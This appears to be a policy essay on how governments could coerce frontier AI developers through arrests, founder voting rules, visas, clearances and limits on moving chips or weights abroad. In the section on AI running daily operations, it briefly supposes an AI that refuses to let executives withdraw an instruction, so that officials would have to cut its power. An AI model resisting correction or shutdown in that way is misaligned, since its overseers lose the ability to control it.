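Bail conditions could matter more than time in jail. In 2023 a judge limited Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to a phone without internet access and a laptop that could open only approved websites. A chief executive under the same conditions could not direct a team of AI agents.

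Prosecutors also need a crime to charge, and disagreeing with the government is not a crime. But lying to a federal agent is, with a penalty of up to five years in prison, so an investigation that finds nothing else may still produce a charge. A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a case as political revenge, though judges rarely agree. Grand juries rarely refuse to indict, but several in Washington did in 2025.

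Chinese officials have much more freedom to detain people or stop them from leaving the country. Under the exit law, they can impose an exit ban on national security grounds without a criminal case, and some people learn of the ban only at the airport. In national security cases, police can detain a suspect for six months and deny them a lawyer during that time. Under a separate power, anti-corruption investigators can detain people, including private businesspeople suspected of bribing officials, and don't allow them lawyers.

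### Whether the companies changed

Sanjay Kumar ran Computer Associates, one of the largest American software companies, which had kept its books open after each quarter ended to count later sales toward that quarter. He stepped down as chief executive in April 2004, and prosecutors charged him that September. On the same day, the company agreed to pay $225 million to shareholders and accept an independent examiner in return for a chance to avoid prosecution. It reformed its accounting and went on selling software under new managers. Kumar didn't enter prison until 2007. The threat of prosecution against the company probably did more to change its conduct than anything that happened to Kumar, who had already lost his job.

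On August 24, 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, the chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, at Le Bourget airport near Paris while the case was still being investigated. Investigators suspected Telegram of complicity in its users' crimes, including the distribution of child abuse images, and of refusing to cooperate with the authorities. Durov was released after four days on €5 million bail, but he had to stay in France and report to the police twice a week.

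Telegram had promised to give the authorities a user's phone number and internet address only in terrorism cases. On September 23, within a month of Durov's arrest, it extended this to other criminal suspects who broke its rules. In the first nine months of 2024 it gave American authorities data on 108 users, and by the end of the year the total was 2,253. Durov said that little had changed and that Telegram had been disclosing such data since 2018. Police may also have sent more requests once they expected answers. Even so, the timing and size of the increase suggest that the arrest had an effect.

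Telegram kept running throughout, and Durov did not give in to every demand. French judges questioned him for a fourth time in July 2026, in a session lasting more than six hours, according to the Russian state media report *Павла Дурова вновь допросили во Франции* (Петров, 2026). Durov had said Telegram would leave the French market rather than meet officials' demands. His lawyers say investigators still have no evidence for the accusations.

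China's travel limits on AI staff mainly serve to keep people and knowledge in the country. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. Since early 2026 the authorities have restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Internetua's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). In September officials began telling some executives at AI and chip companies that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. Executives are much less likely to stay abroad if their families can't follow.

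Some such limits have existed in China for years, according to *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* in the Slovenian magazine Monitor. DeepSeek has continued to release models, and there is no clear sign that the limits have changed what it builds. Bloomberg suggests that the limits may push ambitious specialists to leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict.

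Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore in 2025 (China Money Network, *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules*, 2026). Meta then bought it for more than $2 billion. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had called two of Manus's founders to a meeting in Beijing and then barred them from leaving China.

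China's economic planning agency also ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). In August, Manus canceled the deal and resumed operating independently, according to *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (CNA, 2026).

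The company's conduct changed, but the reported exit ban may have been only part of the reason. Meta, the buyer, earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, which gave Beijing leverage over it too. Moving the company to Singapore did not protect founders who returned to China.

### Successors, loyal staff and flight

A company can prepare for the loss of its leader by authorizing others to act. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or a designated alternate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Arresting Altman would therefore not stop a release by itself. Officials would also have to pressure his replacement or the safety committee, which can halt a release.

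A formal successor is not much use if the staff won't follow them. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and appointed two successive interim chief executives within three days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned four days after his firing, and most of the directors who fired him lost their seats.

An employee revolt like the one that helped reinstate Sam Altman at OpenAI in 2023 would not get him out of jail, because prosecutors, unlike the board, don't need OpenAI's employees to keep working. A revolt would matter if the government wanted the company's help. If the arrest were meant to speed up a military project, the engineers could stop the project by walking out.

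An arrest can also make an executive more popular. Telegram rose in the download charts after Durov was arrested, and Elon Musk campaigned for his release. A leader who expects to become a hero may hold out longer, and successors may find it harder to compromise without looking disloyal.

An executive who expects arrest may leave the country first. Carlos Ghosn, the former chairman of Nissan, escaped from Japan in 2019 while on bail, hidden in a box aboard a private jet. He reached Lebanon, which does not extradite its citizens. An AI executive could give instructions from abroad, but employees who carried them out at home would risk arrest.

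### Anthropic's seven founders

The founders' special share, which carries 50.1% of Anthropic's general vote, belongs to a holding company with seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can decide how to use that vote, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026).

If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders lose the share's votes altogether once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

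The summary of this structure in the front pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) does not mention detention. The 90-day rule depends on membership, so a founder in jail would apparently still count unless the holding company's rules said otherwise. The founder could probably vote through a lawyer. But a government that held founders without outside contact, or a judge who barred them from company business, might prevent them from voting even though they remained members.

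The table shows how many votes the remaining founders would need, assuming that nobody takes the missing founders' places.

| Founders missing | Still members but unable to vote | No longer members |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| 2 | 4 of the other 5 | 3 of the other 5 |
| 3 | All 4 others | 3 of the other 4 |
| 4 | No majority is possible, so the share follows the public vote | 2 of the other 3 |
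| 5 | No majority is possible, so the share follows the public vote | Founders' control ends after 90 days |

Silencing four founders could therefore end their control at the next vote, while forcing out five would take three months to do so. If four resigned, perhaps as part of plea deals, two of the remaining three could direct more than half of the general vote. Officials who had won over those two would have no reason to force out anyone else.

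*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the filing also lets the founders name confidential, ranked successors. If a successor could quickly take over a jailed founder's vote, officials would gain little from an arrest and would not know in advance who they would be dealing with next.

The founders' votes don't give them full control of the board, because Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them, and expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. Forcing the founders out would therefore give more power to the trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, but would not give a government control of the company.

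Public shareholders also could not replace the whole board at once. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reports that directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the special share is gone.

Losing the founders' work would hurt Anthropic sooner than losing their votes. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes Dario Amodei as chief executive, his sister Daniela as president and board chair, and Brown as in charge of computing. An arrest that kept Brown from negotiating with cloud companies could disrupt Anthropic within weeks, even if the founders kept their votes.

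### When AI systems run daily operations

If AI systems ran Anthropic's daily operations, arresting its executives would interrupt much less of the work, because the systems could keep writing code, running experiments and answering customers. The state could not coerce the systems by threatening them with prison, and detaining the staff might remove the only people who knew how to shut them down.

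The company would still need people for some legal acts. Delaware law requires every corporate director to be a human being, and banks and cloud companies want an authorized person to sign large contracts. Officials could block a new lease or share sale by arresting or pressuring those people. But if the company had already paid for its computing, the AI might need no new signatures for months.

The effect of an arrest would also depend on whose orders the AI followed. If it obeyed the chief executive, officials could offer the executive a lighter sentence in return for ordering it to stop. The company might try to prevent this by telling the AI in advance to ignore anyone in custody. The executives who gave that instruction could face obstruction charges, and the AI might refuse to let them withdraw it. Officials would then have to cut the AI's power or find someone with direct access to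 the machines.

Automation could instead make a takeover easier. If the AI does the staff's work and accepts orders from three executives, officials may need to persuade only those three.

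## Visas and security clearances as pressure on research staff

Officials can also pressure a developer's researchers without arresting anyone. In the United States, immigration agencies decide whether foreign researchers may stay and work, and the president's administration decides who may see classified information. These two powers affect almost entirely different people, because only foreigners need visas and normally only citizens can get security clearances.

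### How many researchers are foreign nationals

No leading AI developer appears to publish its staff's citizenship or visa status. Most available figures count where people were born or studied, so they include many who are now citizens. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence lab were immigrants, seven of them from China.

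The Paulson Institute's Global AI Talent Tracker classifies leading researchers by the country of their first degree. In 2022, 38% of those working at US institutions had earned that degree in China and 37% in the United States. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, cites the tracker in *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025) as evidence of growing dependence on Chinese talent. According to the legal website Lawfare, roughly 70% of Silicon Valley's college-educated tech workers are foreign-born, a figure that also includes US citizens.

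International students make up about 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields, according to the think tank EIG. After graduating, they typically work under permission tied to their student status, then on an H-1B visa for skilled employees, and finally as permanent residents. Younger researchers are therefore the most exposed to visa pressure. Indians and Chinese are also especially exposed, because the law limits each country's share of new permanent residents. Indians in the ordinary skilled-worker queue can wait more than ten years, though the most distinguished researchers have a faster queue. About 71% of the H-1B petitions approved in 2024 were for people born in India and 12% for people born in China.

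### How a researcher can lose the right to stay

| Status | Typical holder | Who can end it | How fast | How to fight it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student work permission | Recent graduate, for one year, or three in technical fields | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), by closing the student's record | Same day | Lawsuit or request for reinstatement |
| H-1B | Skilled employee, usually for up to six years | US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), by revoking the employer's petition | Usually weeks or months, because the employer gets 30 days to reply | Employer's appeal within the agency, or a lawsuit |
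| O-1 | Person of "extraordinary ability", with no limit on renewals | USCIS, in the same way | Usually weeks or months | As for H-1B |
| Permanent residence | Immigrant who may stay indefinitely | Usually an immigration judge, at the government's request | Months to years | Appeals to an immigration board, then a federal court |
| Citizenship by naturalization | Immigrant who has become a citizen | Federal court, usually for fraud in the application | Usually years | Ordinary appeals |

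The State Department can act faster by revoking a researcher's visa, which permits travel to the US border. The department does not need to hold a hearing, and courts can review the revocation only in a deportation case where it is the only ground for removal. A researcher who was abroad would be unable to return, while one already in the US could usually keep working until the immigration agencies acted too.

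In spring 2025 ICE closed the records of more than 4,700 foreign students, many of whom had only minor contact with the police. Of the 21 lawsuits Brookings counted in which the student's subject was known, nine involved computer science or a related field. Judges issued a series of emergency orders, and the government began restoring the records within weeks.

Permanent residents have much stronger legal protection, but ICE can detain them while it seeks to deport them. It held Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate and permanent resident, for 104 days in 2025 after the Secretary of State decided that his pro-Palestinian activism harmed foreign policy. Losing its head of training for that long would harm a developer even if the researcher eventually won the case.

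Officials can also delay a renewal. An H-1B or O-1 employee who applies on time may keep working for up to 240 days while waiting, so a delay would stop their work only after about eight months. In December 2025 USCIS froze pending applications from nationals of 19 countries, including Iran. A freeze like that can affect a whole team even if officials accuse no one of wrongdoing.

H-1B and O-1 employees who lose their jobs can currently get up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed ending this grace period, the immigration law firm Fragomen reports. Foreign researchers would then need to arrange their next job before leaving a company, which would make them easier for the government to intimidate but also harder for rival companies to hire away.

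### The $100,000 fee

On September 19, 2025, President Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B petitions. Employers normally pay about $2,000 to $5,000, according to *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (Pavithran, 2026). The order did not cover standard renewals or, in general, foreign students already in the country.

A federal judge in Washington upheld the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas in December 2025, relying on the president's power to restrict the entry of foreigners. But in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He considered it a tax that Congress had not authorized. An appeals court refused to put his ruling on hold in July (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). Barnes & Thornburg explained that the government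 therefore could not collect the fee anywhere in the country while its appeal continued.

A California judge has since struck down the policies behind the fee on procedural grounds, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. In September, Trump nevertheless extended his order for another year. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a fee of $103,265 through the normal rulemaking process. The fee would apply to every petition that counts toward the annual H-1B limit, including those for students already in the country.

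The fee did not noticeably discourage frontier developers from seeking foreign staff. Between early 2025 and early 2026, certified H-1B applications rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic, from 20 to 63 at OpenAI and from 641 to 765 at Nvidia (Business Today, 2026). They fell by 64% at Google, 30% at Amazon and 20% at Microsoft.

These numbers are a poor measure of the fee's effect. Munis (2026), in *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, notes that Nvidia's count includes promotions and transfers, and most workers already in the country were exempt. Anthropic was also growing fast while Google was laying people off. But Anthropic could clearly afford the fee. If all 59 applications had triggered it, the company would have owed $5.9 million, about what it spent on personnel every eight hours.

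Smaller employers had more reason to apply for fewer visas. Munis reports that applications for the annual H-1B allocation fell 38%, from 343,981 to 211,600. The government had also begun favoring higher-paid jobs in the visa lottery, so the fee probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

The order's exemption clause is the part most useful against a single developer. It lets the Homeland Security Secretary exempt a whole company or industry in the national interest. Officials could exempt OpenAI's recruits but not Anthropic's, without announcing a penalty. Anthropic would just pay a fee of this size, but it would not have that option if the president used the same design for a complete ban on new foreign workers.

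### What a security clearance opens

A security clearance lets people see the classified information they need for their work. A company also needs a facility clearance for most classified contracts, and its senior managers must normally hold personal clearances for the company to keep it. If those managers lost their clearances and the company couldn't find cleared replacements, it could lose all its classified work. A developer without cleared staff could still sell to ordinary customers, but its engineers couldn't repair a model on a classified military network.

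The Pentagon's blacklist has already closed much of the classified market to Anthropic. Clearances matter more to Amazon and Microsoft, which run classified computing for intelligence agencies and also host AI developers. A threat to their clearances could persuade them to pressure a developer that had none of its own.

The president has wide discretion over security clearances because the commander in chief controls military secrets. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should generally not second-guess clearance decisions. Lower courts have followed it. Judge Katsas (2024), who later wrote the ruling against Anthropic, rejected the claims of an FBI employee who had lost his clearance after failing three polygraph tests. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026)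 describes a similar result for a man who said officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for a discrimination complaint.

### SentinelOne and the law firms

On April 9, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to suspend the security clearances of everyone at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company that had hired Chris Krebs. As head of the government's cybersecurity agency, Krebs had refused to support the false claim that Trump won the 2020 election. Trump also ordered officials to investigate Krebs.

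The direct loss to SentinelOne was small. Help Net Security's *Trump orders revocation of security clearances for Chris Krebs, SentinelOne* reports that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances. The company promised to cooperate and did not sue. Krebs resigned about a week after the order (The Register's *Krebs throws himself on the grenade, resigns from SentinelOne* (2025)). Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne* (2025) reports that other companies mostly said nothing.

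SentinelOne kept its ordinary customers after the suspension of its clearances, but the suspension served as a warning to every company that sold to the government that hiring one of the president's critics could put its own clearances at risk. An AI developer might respond by not hiring an outspoken safety researcher, without anyone outside the company knowing why.

Several law firms fought similar orders in court and won. In March 2025 Trump suspended clearances at Perkins Coie, which had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and told agencies to restrict its staff's access to federal buildings. Howell (2025), in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, struck down the whole order on May 2. She distinguished suspending an entire firm's clearances from deciding whether one person could be trusted. Her emergency ruling in March had not covered the clearances, so they stayed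 suspended for eight weeks.

Judges also ruled for three other firms. In a later case about one lawyer's clearance, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) wrote that broad discretion warrants "deference, not immunity from judicial review of constitutional claims". Nine other firms made deals with Trump instead, promising about $940 million of free legal work in total. They apparently valued keeping their clients calm more than winning in court months later.

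The government has appealed its losses. In May 2026 its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that courts could not review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance even if the reason were race, religion or someone's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2025). The firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that there was no precedent for suspending everyone's clearance without individual review, The Texas Lawbook reports. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If the government wins, a clearance order against everyone at an AI developer would be almost impossible to challenge.

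### How much pressure this puts on a developer

Control over visas and security clearances does not let the state stop a training run quickly. ICE can close a graduate's immigration record in a day, but removing a large part of a research team would take weeks at best, and colleagues could take over some of the work in that time. Revoking staff clearances would barely affect a developer's commercial models.

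The threat of removal may have more effect than actual removals. Researchers on temporary visas have homes and often children in the United States, so they may leave a project that officials dislike before anyone revokes their visas. A developer could reassure them by paying for lawyers or offering them jobs at an office in London or Zurich. They could keep working remotely from there, unless officials also issued an export order like the one that barred Anthropic's foreign staff from its models in June 2026.

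Researchers whom a government drives out can go to work for its rivals. In 1950 American officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California whom they suspected of being a Communist. They kept him from leaving for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the development of its ballistic missiles. Dan Kimball, a former Navy Secretary, called this "the stupidest thing this country ever did". In October 2025 China introduced a new visa for young scientists and engineers.

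So far, most leading Chinese researchers have stayed in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 of them who worked at US institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there, even though 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese in a 2021 survey it cites felt that the US government had racially profiled them. But the researchers Carnegie followed could choose to stay. If the government ended a researcher's permission to stay, a Chinese developer would be an obvious next employer.

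### When AI does more of the research

Anthropic's figures suggest that AI is taking over part of its researchers' work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude picks the better next step in a research project 64% of the time. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's models.

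AI could also make it easier to replace a researcher who has left. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. However, repeating a departed colleague's experiments is much easier than knowing which ones to try next.

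In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If output rises in proportion to the number of researchers, a company with less than a twofold speedup that lost half its researchers would do less research with AI than its full staff had done without it. Visa pressure could therefore still seriously harm a developer at that stage.

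To see how this might change, suppose 30% of a developer's researchers hold temporary visas and the government removes them all. If the work that AI leads continues without them, the company loses:

share of research lost = 0.30 × (1 − share led by AI)

The loss is about 22% if AI leads 26% of the work, and 3% if it leads 90%. But if every project still needs a person to make some decisions, the loss could stay near 30% until the remaining staff learn to handle more projects each.

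Anthropic's paper also considers a future in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 100,000. If those 100 people were American citizens without clearances, the state could not use visas or clearances to pressure them. Expelling the foreign researchers the company no longer needed could then help a rival country more than it hurt the company.

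## Whether a company could move out of reach

Redwood Research argued in 2026 that an American frontier developer probably couldn't escape Washington's control by moving abroad. The company would have to take its chips, staff, money and model weights with it, and the president could block most of that without asking Congress.

### Why leaving is hard

Under US law, shipping controlled chips abroad is an export even if the company keeps them for its own use, so officials can refuse to license it. Moving abroad would also require payments to foreign landlords, suppliers and banks, which the president could try to block under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

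Redwood Research considers a secret move impossible. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to plan it, and some would talk. Smugglers often carry chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need to move millions. Any American bank, cloud provider or shipping company that helped could face prosecution too.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so they have few of their own to move abroad. Google and Meta own large numbers of chips, but they also have enormous American businesses that officials could punish.

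Employees could still leave as individuals and take their savings with them. Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded the French developer Mistral, and the US government did not stop them. Redwood Research expects that a company rebuilt abroad with only its employees would lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead.

Blocking a move is also easier than nationalizing a company. Officials who refuse an export license don't have to pay for the company, manage it or persuade its researchers to keep working.

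### How much computing is already abroad

No frontier developer appears to publish its computing power by country, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips but not where they are. But Epoch AI finds that the five AI data centers with the most computing power are all in the United States, although DayOne's 473 MW site at Nusajaya, Malaysia, ranks fifth by electrical power.

OpenAI's largest foreign project is Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* put its working capacity at zero in mid-November 2026 and projected 200 MW for December, although the latest detailed satellite image was a year old. The 200 MW first phase would hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents, or about 4% of OpenAI's computing power if the total quadrupled again in 2026.

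OpenAI may not use the UAE data center soon. In September it paused plans to lease the site after war damage to similar facilities, according to a Financial Times report relayed by ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026). It had already paused a British project in April, citing regulation and energy costs (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026)). The British site was also small. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Stargate Pause Puts 5,000 UK Jobs, AI Growth Plans at Risk* gives its planned size as up to 8,000 chips at first and 31,000 later.

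Anthropic would have to replace far more computing capacity than these projects could offer. It signed deals for 14.8 GW in 11 months, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). That is about three times the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first part.

A data center built with a foreign partner can still be in the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*, reports that the chips in that deal will be in West Virginia. Macquarie, an Australian bank, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, are paying for other new Anthropic data centers, also in the United States (Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*).

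### Moving gradually

A better plan would be to leave the existing chips behind and install new ones abroad. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Redwood Research's essay argues that the location of today's hardware won't matter in two years or more. The arithmetic supports this. If a company's computing power multiplies by *g* each year and it puts a share *s* of its new chips abroad, then after *t* years:

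share of computing abroad = s × (1 − 1 ÷ g^t)

| Share of new chips placed abroad | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 94% |
| Half | 38% | 47% |
| One tenth | 7.5% | 9.4% |

The table assumes that computing power quadruples each year, no chips fail and the company starts with no chips abroad. A company could therefore move most of its computing abroad within a year without shipping any old chips, if it could find the buildings and power.

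A company could not move out of reach unnoticed. Large data centers show up in satellite images long before they open, and a listed company like Anthropic has to tell investors about major commitments. Exporting advanced chips to the Gulf also requires a US license. Epoch AI cites reports that G42, the Emirati company leading the Abu Dhabi project, and its American partner Oracle may acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If so, the US government effectively sets the pace of the move.

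Moving would also take years. Workers began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to reach its full gigawatt of capacity in January 2028. A company that waited until it had superhuman AI to start moving would still have nearly all its chips in the United States. If it started earlier, it would have less to offer a new host country and no superhuman AI to help it resist its own government.

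### Whether Washington would stop it

Redwood Research compares a frontier developer leaving the United States to the weapons maker Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. It expects weeks of front-page coverage and fear that other companies would follow. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls AI dominance a "national security imperative". The Biden administration issued a rule, since rescinded, that would have made companies keep at least half their computing in the United States.

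One objection is that the government has allowed Nvidia to sell chips to China and helped American companies build in the Gulf. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI thanked President Trump for making the project possible. Redwood Research replies that chip sales bring profits to American companies and that officials can stop them later, but would struggle to bring back a company that had left. This distinction is sensible for a sudden departure but less useful for a gradual one, because each new foreign data center can look like another profitable American investment.

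Trump hardened his stance on such projects on November 20, 2026, when he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad and said he would not allow a project in Finland to proceed (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no details on enforcement and had not yet told his own officials (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He would need Congress to impose a new tax, but could impose new limits on chip exports without it. The threat is weak evidence of a settled policy, but it suggests that even a gradual move would anger the White House.

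Officials who dislike a company may still refuse to let it move abroad. Two days after the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's two best models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that his department had thrown the company out of its building "forever" (Fortune (2026)).

### Moving only the headquarters

Another commenter on Redwood Research's essay suggests that a company could move to Europe and keep using American data centers. Small companies can change their legal home. Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) describes one that did.

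Reincorporating abroad would change little for Anthropic or OpenAI. Officials could still cut the power to the data centers or order Amazon to stop serving the company. The move might make sanctions easier, because IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property and a foreign parent company would supply one. American tax law also generally keeps treating a reincorporated company as American if its old shareholders still own at least 80% of it.

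### Whether an ally would protect it

Some allies have a motive to take in a frontier AI developer, because hosting one would give them a provider of their own. After the June order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on American providers. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said, according to Associated Press' *Canadian PM warns US restrictions on Anthropic show danger* (2026).

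Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so Washington would have many ways to retaliate if Canada sheltered an American developer. A friendly government also can't make private companies take the risk. In 2018 the European Union forbade its companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran, but the French oil company Total still left its Iranian gas project rather than endanger its American business. A developer in Toronto or Paris would need a government, banks and chip suppliers that were all willing to defy Washington.

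The UAE has more money and energy to offer. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region have discussed joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. This weakens the claim by one of Redwood Research's commenters that only American investors can pay for frontier AI. But the UAE has already agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for US technology, including Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Stargate site is also near an air base that hosts American troops. If Washington asked G42 to disconnect OpenAI and it refused, the UAE could lose its chip supply and strain its relations with the United States, which helps defend it.

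### What the new host would control

A company that moved to Abu Dhabi would exchange one government's chokepoints for another's. Emirati officials would control its land, visas and electricity, and G42 would probably own the company's chips. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42.

In the United States, a president who wants to stop a developer may need help from a utility, a cloud company or a state official. A judge can also block the president's order, as Judge Lin did in Anthropic's case. A foreign company in a dispute with Sheikh Tahnoun would have much less reason to expect that kind of protection. The company might still prefer the UAE if the two governments wanted different things from it, but if they came to want the same things, it would have fewer independent institutions to turn to in the UAE.

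A company that moved its data centers to the UAE would also expose them to Iranian attack, a danger that data centers in Indiana don't face. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reports that Emirati officials now plan to spread the campus over several sites and are considering air defenses and underground buildings.

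### Sending the weights abroad

Copying the weights is much quicker than moving the company, and once a copy is abroad, American officials cannot be sure of getting every copy back.

Redwood Research writes that moving a developer's intellectual property would be illegal, but this depends on the model and the date. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May. The June 2026 order named only two models and is no longer in force. Without such an order, an American developer can probably send weights to a friendly country legally. Amazon has already offered Claude from data centers in Frankfurt and Tokyo, so copies of some models have been on machines abroad that an American company controls.

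Another letter from the Commerce Department could make further copying a crime, but it would not erase existing copies. The encryption program PGP is a precedent. It spread abroad in 1991, when American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Prosecutors investigated its author, Phil Zimmermann, for three years before dropping the case, and by then people all over the world were using the program.

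The copied model would still need chips, but far fewer than its developer uses. At about 25 H100s for each copy of the trillion-weight model described earlier, even the 31,000 chips once planned for Britain could run 1,240 copies. Those chips would need about 43 MW, which is small for an AI data center. The first phase of Stargate UAE could run about 10,000 copies, compared with about 70,000 on all the computing capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If the model were superhuman, even 1,240 copies could do a great deal of research.

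If a company copied its model's weights abroad, the host government might get most of the benefit. It would control the building and the electricity, and it could eventually learn to run the model without the company. Executives who stayed in America could go to prison. Those who left would have a small fraction of their old computing power, while rivals at home kept growing. Copying the weights could undermine Washington's control over the model without giving the company much independence.

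### Data centers in orbit or at sea

The largest AI data centers are all on land, and moving one off land would not put it outside the law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must supervise their companies' activities in space. American companies need a US license to launch even from another country. A data center the size of Stargate UAE's first phase would need about a thousand times the roughly 0.2 MW that the International Space Station's solar panels produce. Redwood Research points out that a company with data centers in space would still need new chips from Earth. A ship is under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, and a floating data center would still depend on deliveries of fuel and spare parts.

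### The threat to leave

AI companies have made this kind of threat before. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. He had threatened only to give up customers, which is much easier than giving up data centers.

A threat to build the next data center elsewhere is more believable than a threat to move the company. When OpenAI paused its British project, it said it would go ahead once regulation and energy costs were right. American counties and states face the same pressure, because a developer can choose another site without leaving the country.

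A developer's threat to leave the United States is weak because the president can block chip exports, and officials know that the company would lose most of its computing power by leaving. The developer could more credibly warn that its researchers would quit and join foreign companies one by one, since the government has no easy way to keep hundreds of American citizens from changing jobs.

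## What it costs a government to use these powers

The United States government may find it hard to punish a frontier developer, even one that can't leave the country, because federal agencies use the developer's models and many Americans may own its shares. In 2026 officials reduced this problem by finding other suppliers and making private requests before issuing orders.

### When a threat is credible

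Suppose a company has refused a demand and officials have to decide whether to carry out their threat. They have a reason to go ahead if:

chance that the company then gives in × value of its compliance > cost to the government of acting

If the government relies on the company's AI, most of that cost comes from losing it:

cost = monthly loss without the AI × months needed to replace it

The figures in the table are invented.

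| | Small firm | Firm the state relies on | Same firm, with a replacement nearly ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of compliance | $200 million | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Chance that the firm gives in | 80% | 50% | 50% |
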